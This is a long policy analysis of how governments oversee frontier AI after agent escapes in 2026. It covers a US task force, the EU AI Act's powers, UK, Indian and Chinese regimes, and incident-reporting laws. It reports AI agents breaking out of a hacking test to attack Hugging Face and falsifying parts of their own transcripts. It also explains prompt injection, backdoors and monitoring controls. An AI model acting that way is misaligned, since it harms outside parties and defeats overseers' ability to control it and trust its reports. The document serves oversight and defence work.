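On 29 September executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, so later statements list SpaceX instead. The companies agreed to outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on how their models behave. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it seems to have no legal force. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

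When Trump announced the Force five days later, nothing the government had released gave it a role in enforcing the accord. The Force took on such a role at its October meeting, when it set up Clayton's working group. On 3 December, members of the Force met representatives of the six companies, and the White House published the resulting commitments.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
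| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for internal controls in critical areas, including cybersecurity and biosecurity |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent committee of the company's board meet to review compliance |

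Some reports state the last commitment more firmly than the original does. 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) reports that the companies promised to set up independent committees by the end of January. In the White House statement that CNA quotes, each company "will aim to" have such a committee meet, so a company that tries and fails would not break the commitment.

The controls are supposed to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", which describes both the Hugging Face attack and the visa applications. But according to 凤凰网, the companies and the government have not fully defined the "critical areas" the controls must cover. The companies plan to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*. If the industry writes the definition, it will also decide how much it has to monitor.

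Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgement that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. The dates make broken promises easier to spot, such as a company having no external auditor on 1 January. But hiring an auditor may change little, because the company chooses and pays the auditor. OpenAI had already brought in METR and Redwood Research after the Hugging Face attack, on terms that excluded its repair plans from their review. What the auditors may inspect and whether the government sees their findings will matter more than whether they start on time.

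### The Justice Department's own task force

The Justice Department set up a separate Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. Its members come from across the department, including the FBI and the National Security Division. National Law Review sets out its six functions:

- organise the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI;
- stop different offices from getting in each other's way on the same case;
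- recommend enforcement priorities;
- act as the department's main contact with the SIF;
- take over the work of an AI task force from January 2026, which the department had created to challenge state AI laws, and coordinate its civil lawsuits about AI;
- write guidance on prosecutions and on judging companies' compliance, and advise on legislation that avoids "burdensome regulation".

The memorandum is mainly about people who misuse AI, such as foreign spies, criminal organisations and fraudsters. It also covers companies that break the law, but a developer whose agent escapes from a test is not an obvious target. The task force also takes over the January group's work, including its campaign against state laws, which currently impose some of the few binding duties on American AI developers.

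The task force has asked federal prosecutors to notify it when they seek to open an AI investigation and again before they bring charges or settle. They don't appear to need its approval. National Law Review still expects this step to slow investigations, and points out that it gives companies' lawyers another place to argue their case. Because the task force is also the department's link to the SIF, the President's advisers could learn of a case against an AI company before it becomes public.

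### What the member agencies can do

Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would enforce the law against any AI wrongdoing. The Force therefore can't enforce the law itself, because that power belongs to its member agencies.

**The FTC** enforces a broad ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It can demand documents and testimony, and if a company refuses, a federal court can order it to comply. No one else in the Force's leadership has a stronger power to obtain information. By early October the FTC had opened a wide investigation into the safety of Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ δημιουργεί τη «Super Intelligence Force»*. The investigation began before the Force existed, so the Force can't take credit for it.

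If a company tells customers that its model is safe when it knows otherwise, the FTC can bring a standard deception case. A case over a test agent that attacks a stranger's server would be harder, because the FTC would have to show that the company's carelessness was unfair to consumers. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first breach of the general ban, although it can seek fines if the company later violates an FTC order. The Post adds that the investigation could support the administration's position that existing laws are enough. Even a tough inquiry might therefore be used to argue against giving any board new powers.

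The intelligence agencies asked for a larger role in evaluating models after Anthropic's Mythos showed how well AI could find software flaws. Clayton's office coordinates 18 of them. They can tell the Force what foreign hackers are doing and help it warn companies, but they cannot order an American developer to stop a test. The NSA can take part in reviewing new models under Executive Order 14409 only if the developer consents.

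**The Pentagon** can threaten a company's contracts. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the military unrestricted use of its models, because it wanted assurances that the military would not use them for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth labelled the company a "supply chain risk". *Trump Orders US Agencies to Stop Using Anthropic Technology* (2026), an Associated Press report in The Japan News, states that Anthropic could afford to lose the contract but that the label threatened its partnerships with other businesses. The episode shows that the government can seriously harm a company without a new law, and that it need not use this power to promote safety, since it was punishing Anthropic for keeping restrictions on its model.

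Commerce, the one department that has forced a frontier model offline, has none of the four leadership posts.

### The test sheet for seven decisions

Press accounts of the charter mention no voting rule, budget or permanent staff. The Force issues no binding orders, so there is nothing to appeal, but companies can challenge a member agency's order in court.

| Decision | Holder | Legal source | Trigger | Default | Penalty |
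|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report an incident | The company | None for the Force's demand; state law in some cases | The company's own judgement | The Force may never hear of it | None named |
| Hand over data | The FTC or the Justice Department | Consumer protection and criminal law | A suspected breach of those laws | The company keeps its records | Court sanctions for refusing |
| Warn others | The company, or an agency that has the information | None needed in most cases | None set | Nobody outside is warned | None |
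| Order containment | The company; Commerce for foreign access to a model | Export law, though lawyers dispute the fit | Commerce's view of the risk | The system keeps running | Criminal charges |
| Investigate and publish | The FTC or the Justice Department for companies; the Force for its own report | As for data; the charter for the report | A suspected breach; the 120-day deadline | The company's account stands | Court sanctions for obstruction |
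| Require repairs | The company; the FTC if it wins or negotiates an order | Consumer protection law | A finding against the company, or a settlement | The company restarts when it chooses | Fines for violating an order |
| Penalise | The courts, in cases that the FTC or the Justice Department brings | Consumer protection and criminal law | A proven violation | No penalty | Fines, or prison for crimes |

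The Force cannot make any decision that binds a company. It has some influence over repairs, though no legal power, if the December deadlines lead companies to add controls they would otherwise have put off. It may have similar influence over reporting, but nobody has yet shown that a company disclosed more because of the Force's warning. Its role in containment is symbolic so far, because in a repeat of the Hugging Face attack it could only ask OpenAI to stop.

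### The case that the Force is for show

The Force followed a summer of AI break-ins, repeated calls for regulation from AI executives, and a week in which President Trump hosted the industry at lunch. He had ruled out federal rules, but he could announce a task force without agreeing to any.

Its membership fits this reading. Michael has repeatedly opposed tougher regulation of AI companies. Kupor came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the Post describes his close ties to investors who fund AI development. Sacks, who is to lead the risk study, has resisted calls to slow AI development. Clayton told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" and that he expects oversight to develop through discussion with the industry, as risk models did in banking.

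Blame avoidance explains the division of labour between the government and the companies. The day before Trump's announcement, Axios published an interview in which Bessent said that "the people at the labs" had to accept responsibility (The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*). Under the accord the companies police themselves, so after the next incident officials can blame a company for breaking its promise rather than the lack of a law. The Force's report is also due three months after the November midterm elections. At the December meeting, officials and companies jointly repeated the reassurance, which may well be correct, that recent AI discoveries affecting encryption "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

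Two House Democrats made similar criticisms. Lori Trahan said the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress, and Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete protections or serve as a public-relations exercise.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The timing of the announcement proves little, and the election may not have influenced the report's due date, since 120 days is a short time for a study of this size. People who dislike regulation can still enforce existing law, as Ferguson's FTC is trying to do. The limits on the Force's recommendations are better evidence, because a government that wanted a strong board would have little reason to tell it to stay within existing powers.

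### The case that the Force is gathering power

The opposite reading rests on what the same administration did in the preceding months. In February it cut Anthropic off from federal work. In June it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and two weeks later OpenAI accepted a limited launch that the government had no power to impose. Bloomberg called the June order the most significant government intervention ever in an AI company's business, according to Investor.bg's *Спирането на модела на Anthropic бележи обрат в САЩ*. The June order came within days of an executive order disclaiming any licensing of models. Given that record, the lack of a statute is poor evidence that the administration will hold back.

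Several of the people who can use or influence these powers now sit on the Force. Hegseth applied the supply-chain label, and Bessent was a key participant in the June negotiations with Anthropic. If a company ignores one of them, the others will probably hear of it. The Force could therefore get results without issuing an order, by agreeing which agency should make the next threat. Companies are also unusually vulnerable to this pressure. Anthropic, for example, filed for a stock market listing in October, and a public quarrel with the government is expensive for a company about to sell shares.

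The Force has also gained influence. At its launch on 4 October it had no stated role in the accord, but by December it was agreeing on dates with the companies that signed. Michael is designing a system for labs to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). The Justice Department has created an office to work with the Force. If the February report recommends a legal duty to notify the government, Congress will have a proposal from a Republican White House. The National Security Council also began as an advisory body and grew because presidents found it useful.

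But the forceful acts of February and June happened without the Force, which shows that individual agencies have power and that a president willing to use it doesn't need a task force. A joint body might slow a department down by including opponents of action. The reading also assumes that the members want the same things. The Post describes the four leaders as representing different interests after disputes inside the government over AI policy, and nobody outside knows how they settle disagreements.

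The Force's conduct so far fits the first reading better, because there is no penalty for refusing anything it has asked for. The second reading is a reasonable forecast of what its members could do together. It is somewhat worrying, because power that rests on coordinated threats has no published rules for when it will be used and no appeal process. A company that is out of favour for other reasons could be targeted first.

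### Events that would tell them apart

| Event | Expected if the Force is for show | Expected if it is gathering power |
|---|---|---|
| A company misses the 31 December deadline for an auditor | A new date, or silence | A member agency acts, for instance by holding up a contract |
| An outsider discovers an incident that a company kept quiet | Another warning | The FTC or the Justice Department opens a case in which the silence counts against the company |
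| Michael's reporting system starts | Companies decide what to report | It has a definition, a time limit and a consequence for ignoring it |
| The Force reports, around 12 February | Voluntary standards, or a report that stays secret | A draft law with penalties, which Trump sends to Congress |
| The 120 days run out | The Force dissolves, or continues with nothing new | Trump extends it and gives it staff and money |
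| The FTC finishes its investigation | It closes the case without an order | It imposes binding rules on how a company runs its tests |

The hidden incident would be the most informative, because prompt reporting is the only thing the Force has publicly demanded on its own initiative. An FTC order would be harder to interpret, because the FTC opened its investigation before the Force existed and might have reached the same result alone. The order would count as evidence only if other agencies had supplied information or held back their own cases to help. The auditor deadline comes first, but all six companies can meet it just by signing a contract.

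## AI boards in the European Union, Britain, India and China

The Super Intelligence Force depends on its member agencies' powers. The European Union, Britain and India also separate the bodies that coordinate AI policy from those that can give companies orders, while China links the two more closely.

### The European AI Board

The EU's AI Act created the European Artificial Intelligence Board. Article 65 gives each of the 27 member states one representative, and one of them chairs the meetings. The European Commission's AI Office attends without a vote, but it runs the Board's secretariat and prepares the agenda. This gives it some control over what the Board discusses, including the Office's own work.

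Under Article 66, the Board's job is to "advise and assist" the Commission and the member states. Each member state has one vote on the Board's opinions and recommendations, according to the rules of procedure published by the Commission. Members normally get meeting papers seven days ahead, or three days in urgent cases if the chair agrees, which is too slow for an emergency.

The Board has only a small part in enforcement against the companies that make general-purpose models. The AI Office must consult the Board before evaluating a model but doesn't need its agreement. The Commission informs the Board "as appropriate" when it fines a company.

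Member states have a stronger vote in a separate body, the AI Committee, which examines the Commission's draft rules for carrying out the Act. Under the EU's usual procedure for such rules, a large enough majority of member states can block a draft. This gives governments a binding say over how enforcement works in general, but not over decisions about particular companies.

### What the Commission can order

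The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. They come from four articles:

- Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and any other information it needs to assess whether a company is complying.
- Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model when that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk of harm on a large scale. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work.
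- Article 93 lets the Commission request that a company comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, restrict a model, withdraw it or recall it.
- Article 101 lets the Commission fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 101 allows fines for failing to carry out a measure requested under Article 93, so these requests carry power even though the word "request" usually suggests that a body lacks it. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for refusing.

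*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a procedural law, sets out how far the European Commission can go when it evaluates a model. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, the servers that host it and every level of access that the company's employees have. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would track the evaluators. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with the company in at least the past 12 months. By contrast, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI chose its own reviewers and set the scope of their review.

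Under the same regulation, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can impose interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a preliminary finding that the company has broken the Act.

This power might not have helped in July. OpenAI's agents were running in an internal test, so keeping the model off the market would not have stopped them, and the regulation doesn't make clear whether the Commission could halt the test itself. The penalty for disobeying is also uncertain, because Article 101 mentions measures requested under Article 93 but not interim measures. A company might also argue that the Commission can't create such a power in a procedural regulation.

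A fine takes longer because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The AI Office has wider powers over an AI system (a product built on a model) when the same company makes both. In those cases, it can inspect the company's premises and interview people, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. These powers could matter for agents, which developers usually build on their own models.

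Only some parties can trigger these powers. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can alert the AI Office to a risk or ask the Commission to demand information. Businesses that build a model into their own products can file a formal complaint, but Hugging Face would not gain that right merely because a model had attacked it.

### What the Commission has done since the attack

The European Commission describes informal talks with developers as its "first tool of choice" and plans to use its formal powers when talks are not enough. Anthropic and OpenAI each briefed the Commission before announcing their incidents, according to officials quoted by The Indian Express. At that point the Commission could do little more than talk, because its enforcement powers had not yet taken effect.

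The Commission first used those powers on 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of binding requests. The larger set went to more than 30 companies, but it concerned copyright and training data, so that number is little evidence of how the Commission responded to rogue agents. The other set covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients of that set.

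The scientific panel met on 9 October. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told its members about incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. On the panel's advice, the AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Accounts differ on when the Commission asked about the incidents themselves. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* gives October, but Virkkunen told reporters on 9 November that the Commission had sent specific questions the previous Friday, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). There may have been two rounds, since KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports two requests to each company and dates the replies to 24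 November.

The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learnt of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A legal right to information is of limited use in such cases.

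On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Four months after getting its powers, the Commission had therefore responded to the incidents with one of them, the right to demand information.

The main legal obstacle is still the Act's exemption for research and testing before release. The Commission can argue that the Act applies once an escaped model affects the EU market. Article 55 may give it a better argument, because it requires the makers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them as well as selling them. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Article 55 argument depends only on what the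 company did to prevent the escape, not on where the agent ended up. But the companies could reply that a duty on developers can't override an explicit exemption for research, and no court has settled the point.

Politics may also slow the Commission down, because both companies are American and President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. But the latest replies had arrived only ten days before Bloomberg's report, so it is too early to blame the delay on him.

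### Britain's testers and regulators

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It is part of the government's technology department and has no statutory powers, so developers can refuse to give it a model and ignore its findings.

In April 2024 Politico reported that most leading developers had not let the institute test their models before release, although they had endorsed such testing at a summit the previous November. But by the end of 2024 the institute and its American counterpart had published results from joint pre-release tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

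Developers have also acted on the institute's findings. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to repairs. The institute has no legal power to require such repairs, so it relies on influence. This works best when a repair is easy and the company wants to make it, and is less likely to work when the institute's advice would delay a valuable product.

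The institute belongs to one department, so Britain's closest equivalent to a multi-agency AI board is the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. Its members are the competition authority, the data protection regulator, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority. The four regulators use it to share research and avoid giving companies contradictory guidance. In December 2021 a House of Lords committee proposed giving the forum a statutory basis, but the government did not do so.

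The forum's members can act alone. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X, whose chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of real people. The data protection regulator opened its own investigation the following month. Each relied on its own statute and did not need the forum's permission. Both regulators would have had the same powers without the forum, though they might have found it harder to coordinate.

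These regulators are less suited to dealing with an AI agent that breaks into another company's servers. The data protection regulator could act if the agent exposed personal data, and the police could investigate a crime, but none of the four regulators has a general power to stop an unsafe AI test.

In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Having one regulator would make it clear who is responsible when an incident doesn't fit an existing law. But Ofcom and the other existing regulators would presumably keep their powers over online safety, personal data and finance, so Britain might still need a forum to coordinate them with the new body. The new regulator would also need the institute's expertise. Unless the bill obliged developers to submit models for testing, the regulator could be unable to find out what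 a company's models can do, even if it had the power to punish the company.

### India's proposed governance group

India's IT ministry published its AI governance guidelines in November 2025. They proposed an AI Governance Group to coordinate policy across the government, advised by a committee of experts. The group's members would come from ministries, sector regulators such as the Reserve Bank of India, and advisory bodies such as the government think tank NITI Aayog.

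The guidelines are not law, so they could not give the group power to demand a company's records, stop a test or impose a fine. They also recommended relying on existing laws for now rather than passing a new AI law. A group set up on these terms would be a coordinating board, and any order to a company would have to come from one of its members.

Some Indian agencies do have such powers. Since 2022 the government's computer emergency team, CERT-In, has required organisations to report cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours. The IT ministry can order internet companies to block online content on grounds such as national security and public order. Neither power was designed for frontier models, but either could be useful after an incident.

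The ministry tried to go further on 1 March 2024, when it told online platforms to get the government's permission before offering under-tested AI models to Indian users. Start-ups objected, and lawyers questioned whether the ministry had the authority. Two weeks later it dropped the requirement and asked instead for labels warning users about unreliable output. The group's members may therefore have trouble imposing approval before release unless Parliament passes a law.

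### China's party commissions and its internet regulator

In China, Communist Party commissions coordinate the ministries. The most important one for public AI services is the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which sits above the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator that gives companies orders. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that Zhuang Rongwen, who has led the CAC since 2018, also directs the commission's general office and is a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department.

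In 2023, the CAC and six other agencies issued rules that require a security assessment and a filing for public AI services that could influence public opinion. Asia Society calls the filing system the main clearance mechanism for generative AI. A company can't lawfully launch such a service until it clears the system, so delay keeps the service off the market. In the EU, a model stays available unless the Commission acts.

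The CAC also takes action against services already in use. In April 2025 it began a national campaign against the misuse of AI, including unregistered services and tools that clone voices or swap faces without consent. In June it announced that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed over 960,000 pieces of content in the first stage. These are the regulator's own figures, and "dealt with" can mean anything from a warning to removal. Even so, they show regular enforcement on a scale that none of the other three governments has reported for AI services.

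China also has a multi-agency board with binding power in the neighbouring field of cybersecurity. Thirteen agencies take part in its reviews, which cover purchases by operators of critical infrastructure and some data handling by online platforms. If the agencies can't agree, the case goes to a longer review, and the party commission must approve the result. CFIUS similarly sends its disagreements to the President. In May 2023 the CAC announced that products from the American chip maker Micron had failed a review, and that operators of critical infrastructure should stop buying them.

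These powers might not have stopped the Hugging Face attack either. The 2023 rules do not apply to companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so most internal tests fall outside them. Much of the system also concerns what a model says to users, and a filing process that checks for forbidden content may miss a model's ability to break out of a test.

### Expertise in one place, authority in another

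Asia Society finds that China and the United States share a weakness, which it calls the "expertise-authority gap". The people who know most about testing frontier models often can't give orders, and the agencies with that power often lack the skill to evaluate a model.

Its main American example is CAISI, which has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the government but does not license them. The intelligence and cyber agencies have more authority but less experience judging how a model behaves. The nuclear weapons agency, a partial exception, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024.

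In China, the CAC has authority over AI services, while research institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory have much of the technical knowledge. China's AI Safety and Development Association, which foreign governments might mistake for CAISI's counterpart, is a network of institutions that does not test models itself, though some of its members do.

Asia Society aims to explain why talks between the two countries may achieve little even when their presidents support them. Its evidence is a map of agencies and officials, which shows where skills and legal powers lie but not how often the gap between them has led to a bad decision. It also says the American government has almost no authority over the release of frontier models, which is hard to reconcile with the June export order against Anthropic that it mentions.

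The Commerce Department had both the export power and the testers, yet it imposed that order on a model whose safeguards, according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers had called extraordinarily strong. This suggests that putting expertise and authority in the same department doesn't help much if the person who decides is free to ignore the experts.

The gap between expertise and authority is even clearer in Britain than in the two countries Asia Society studied, because Britain's institute tests the most advanced models but can't order a developer to do anything. The EU has gone furthest towards closing the gap in law, since the AI Office can evaluate a model and the Commission can act on the result. It is harder to judge whether the Office has enough skilled staff, because it has so far only asked questions in the cases of OpenAI and Anthropic.

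### The test sheet for the four governments

The table covers one decision, whether a frontier model may stay available to the public.

| Entry | European Union | Britain | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating body | AI Board | Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum | AI Governance Group, as proposed | Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission |
| Holder | The Commission | The developer, unless a regulator's own law applies | The developer, unless the IT ministry can block the service | The CAC |
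| Legal source | Articles 93 and 101 of the AI Act | No law specific to frontier models | Information Technology Act | The 2023 rules on generative AI and the laws behind them |
| Trigger | A breach of the Act or a serious systemic risk | A breach of a law such as the Online Safety Act | A threat to national security or public order, among other grounds | A planned public launch, or a breach of the rules |
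| Voting rule | None for the Board, which has no vote on the matter | None for the forum | None for the group | None published |
| Default | The model stays available | The model stays available | The model stays available | A service that needs clearance can't lawfully launch |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines under the regulator's own law | Prison or a fine for defying a blocking order | Suspension of the service, among others |
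| Appeal | The EU's courts | Tribunals and courts | The high courts | Administrative review or a lawsuit, in courts under party leadership |

In the EU, Britain and India, enforcement bodies separate from the boards hold the power to give orders. If the EU abolished its AI Board, the Commission would lose a source of advice and a consultation step but could still demand information, restrict models and impose fines. The Board could still write opinions if the Commission lost those powers, but companies could ignore them.

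China is a partial exception. The CAC gives the orders, but the commission above it, unlike an ordinary coordinating board, can settle disputes between ministries and has the final say in contested cybersecurity reviews. That authority comes from the Communist Party's control of the state, so another government couldn't reproduce it by copying the commission's membership or charter.

Pairing a board with an enforcement body does not guarantee that the body will use its powers. In early December the Commission had the broadest legal powers over frontier models of any regulator in the EU, Britain or India, but OpenAI and Anthropic still decided for themselves when their tests were safe to run.

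## Getting incident reports to a board

A board can act only on incidents it hears about. GovAI notes that the public learnt of the AI break-ins of 2026 from independent researchers, government testers, the developers and the companies their agents attacked, even though California and the EU already had reporting laws. For a board to hear of the next incident in time to act, whoever drafts the rules has to decide what companies must report, to whom, how fast and with what evidence, and whether anyone can use the report against them.

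### What counts as an incident

A law can define an incident by the harm it does or by the loss of control over an AI system. California's SB 53 relies mostly on harm. Its "critical safety incidents" are:

- death or injury after a developer loses control of a frontier model, or after outsiders get at the model's weights;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes as starting at fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage;
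- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, and no one has suggested it caused damage near a billion dollars. That explains why Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services testified on 10 August that the attack fell below the threshold. His office later told Mission Local that the Act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

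The deception clause is harder to dismiss. Its exclusion for evaluations looks narrower than Mission Local suggests in describing the Act as covering only incidents outside an evaluation, which is where the attack began. New York's RAISE Act has a matching clause that, as worded in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, and its agents falsified parts of their own transcripts. California could have argued that the clause applied, but it would also have had to show that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely.

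Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes the attack would have been covered by his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The text of SB 1047 supports him. It counted a model acting without a user's request as an incident if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, and it gave developers 72 hours to report. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and has since called for a stronger SB 53. Lawmakers had also weakened SB 53 before passing it, dropping independent audits to meet opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

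### The October 2026 guidance

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by three federal agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) on 16 October 2026, defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set or the operator's ability to oversee it. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The Hugging Face attack easily fits this definition, since OpenAI had told its agents to hack test targets and not another company.

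The guidance contains ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. The examples for the later stages come from National Law Review's summary.

| Stage | Practices | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Staff and organisational readiness | Give agents access only to what their task needs |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Testing and securing the monitors | Keep agents away from the logs that record them |
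| Respond | 5. Keeping and analysing evidence; 6. Shutting down unwanted activity | Pause similar agents as well as the one that misbehaved |
| Recover | 7. Verifying containment before restarting | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls would catch it |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Sharing information publicly | Warn companies whose systems an agent exploited on the way to its target |

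A company that ignores the practices faces no direct penalty, but National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct. It also expects the definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits.

Under the guidance, an action is "instructed" if anyone directed it, including an attacker. An attacker can direct an agent through prompt injection, which hides commands in something the agent reads, such as a web page, or through a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when it encounters a particular signal. The guidance does not treat such actions as the primary cause of a control incident.

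Incident reports should separate prompt injections from actions a model took without instruction. After a prompt injection, engineers have to close the attacker's way in, but after an uninstructed action they have to find out why the model did it and whether other agents with the same training will do it too. A board that counted both together also couldn't tell how often models exceed their limits unprompted.

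A victim may not care about the difference. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga objects that the definition leaves out attacks through prompt injection and that the document is written for AI labs, not for the companies their agents attack. Mitiga has a commercial interest in those companies, but the objection matters for anyone drafting a reporting law, because the cause is often unknown at first. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it didn't know whose model was responsible. The reporting form required by law should therefore include a question about the cause and allow "unknown" as an answer. If the duty to report depended on the cause, a company could delay reporting until it had finished investigating.

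### Near misses

In 1974 a United Airlines crew descended too early on the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a ridge. United warned its own pilots, but other airlines had no reliable way of learning about the close call. About six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board.

The October guidance defines a control near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) goes further and counts near misses as incidents, defining them as events that could have caused harm but didn't. GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and a company's internal use of its models. These changes would have mattered for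 the suspicious scanning that OpenAI noticed on 27 June, which was at least a near miss and arguably a control incident under the October definitions, but probably neither under SB 53.

The main drawback is the number of reports. Developers run huge numbers of tests and agents often try things that fail, so a board could receive more reports of blocked requests than it can review. The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" also leaves the company to decide what to send. A narrower rule would require prompt reports only when an agent got past at least one safeguard, plus a monthly count of the attempts that safeguards stopped, so the board could still see whether attempts were becoming more common. Hoefer adds that a large collection of reports can show which alarming events rarely lead to harm, which could eventually justify dropping some requirements.

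### Who reports, and to whom

The developer and the victim often know different parts of what happened. In mid-July Hugging Face knew about the break-in and OpenAI knew that its agents had misbehaved, but neither had connected the two. An agency that received a report from each might have matched them before the companies did. American law did not provide for this. SB 53 requires developers to report, and CIRCIA, the 2022 cyber incident law, will require victims to report once it takes effect. For now only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*.

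GovAI also recommends more reliable agent attribution, which means tracing an action to a particular agent and its developer. Without it, a victim can report an attack promptly and the board may still not know which company to contact.

People outside a company can report what it leaves out. California has to let the public report critical safety incidents, according to the bill text that Sidley reproduces, and New York will do the same. Outside testers may know more than the public, but LawAI points out that SB 53 doesn't protect them from retaliation. A tester who depends on a developer for access to its models has a strong reason to keep quiet.

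By 2027 a single incident could require reports to California's emergency office, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, the EU's AI Office and CISA. The October guidance also invites companies to report voluntarily to the NSA and CAISI, and the Super Intelligence Force is designing its own reporting channel. A company could tell each body something slightly different and leave none with a full account of the incident. Signs of this failure include an agency learning from the press what another agency already knew, and a victim having to explain the same attack several times.

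Some laws already allow one report to satisfy more than one agency. New York's office can accept federal laws or guidance as alternative reporting standards, as Davis Polk notes. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) describes an exception for companies that report to another federal agency, if that agency has an information-sharing agreement with CISA. A drafter could go further by naming one agency to receive every report and giving it a few hours to forward copies. The deadline matters as much as the single recipient, because agencies were slow to share what they knew during the SolarWinds response.

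Developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). It is unclear how much they use this agreement, and a board can't rely on it because the board doesn't receive the information.

### How fast

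The four laws differ in what sets the clock running as well as in how long it runs.

| Law | What triggers a report | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or compromised weights, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | Frontier developers to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
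| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same as California's | Frontier developers to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to the AI Office | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Enforceable since August 2026 |
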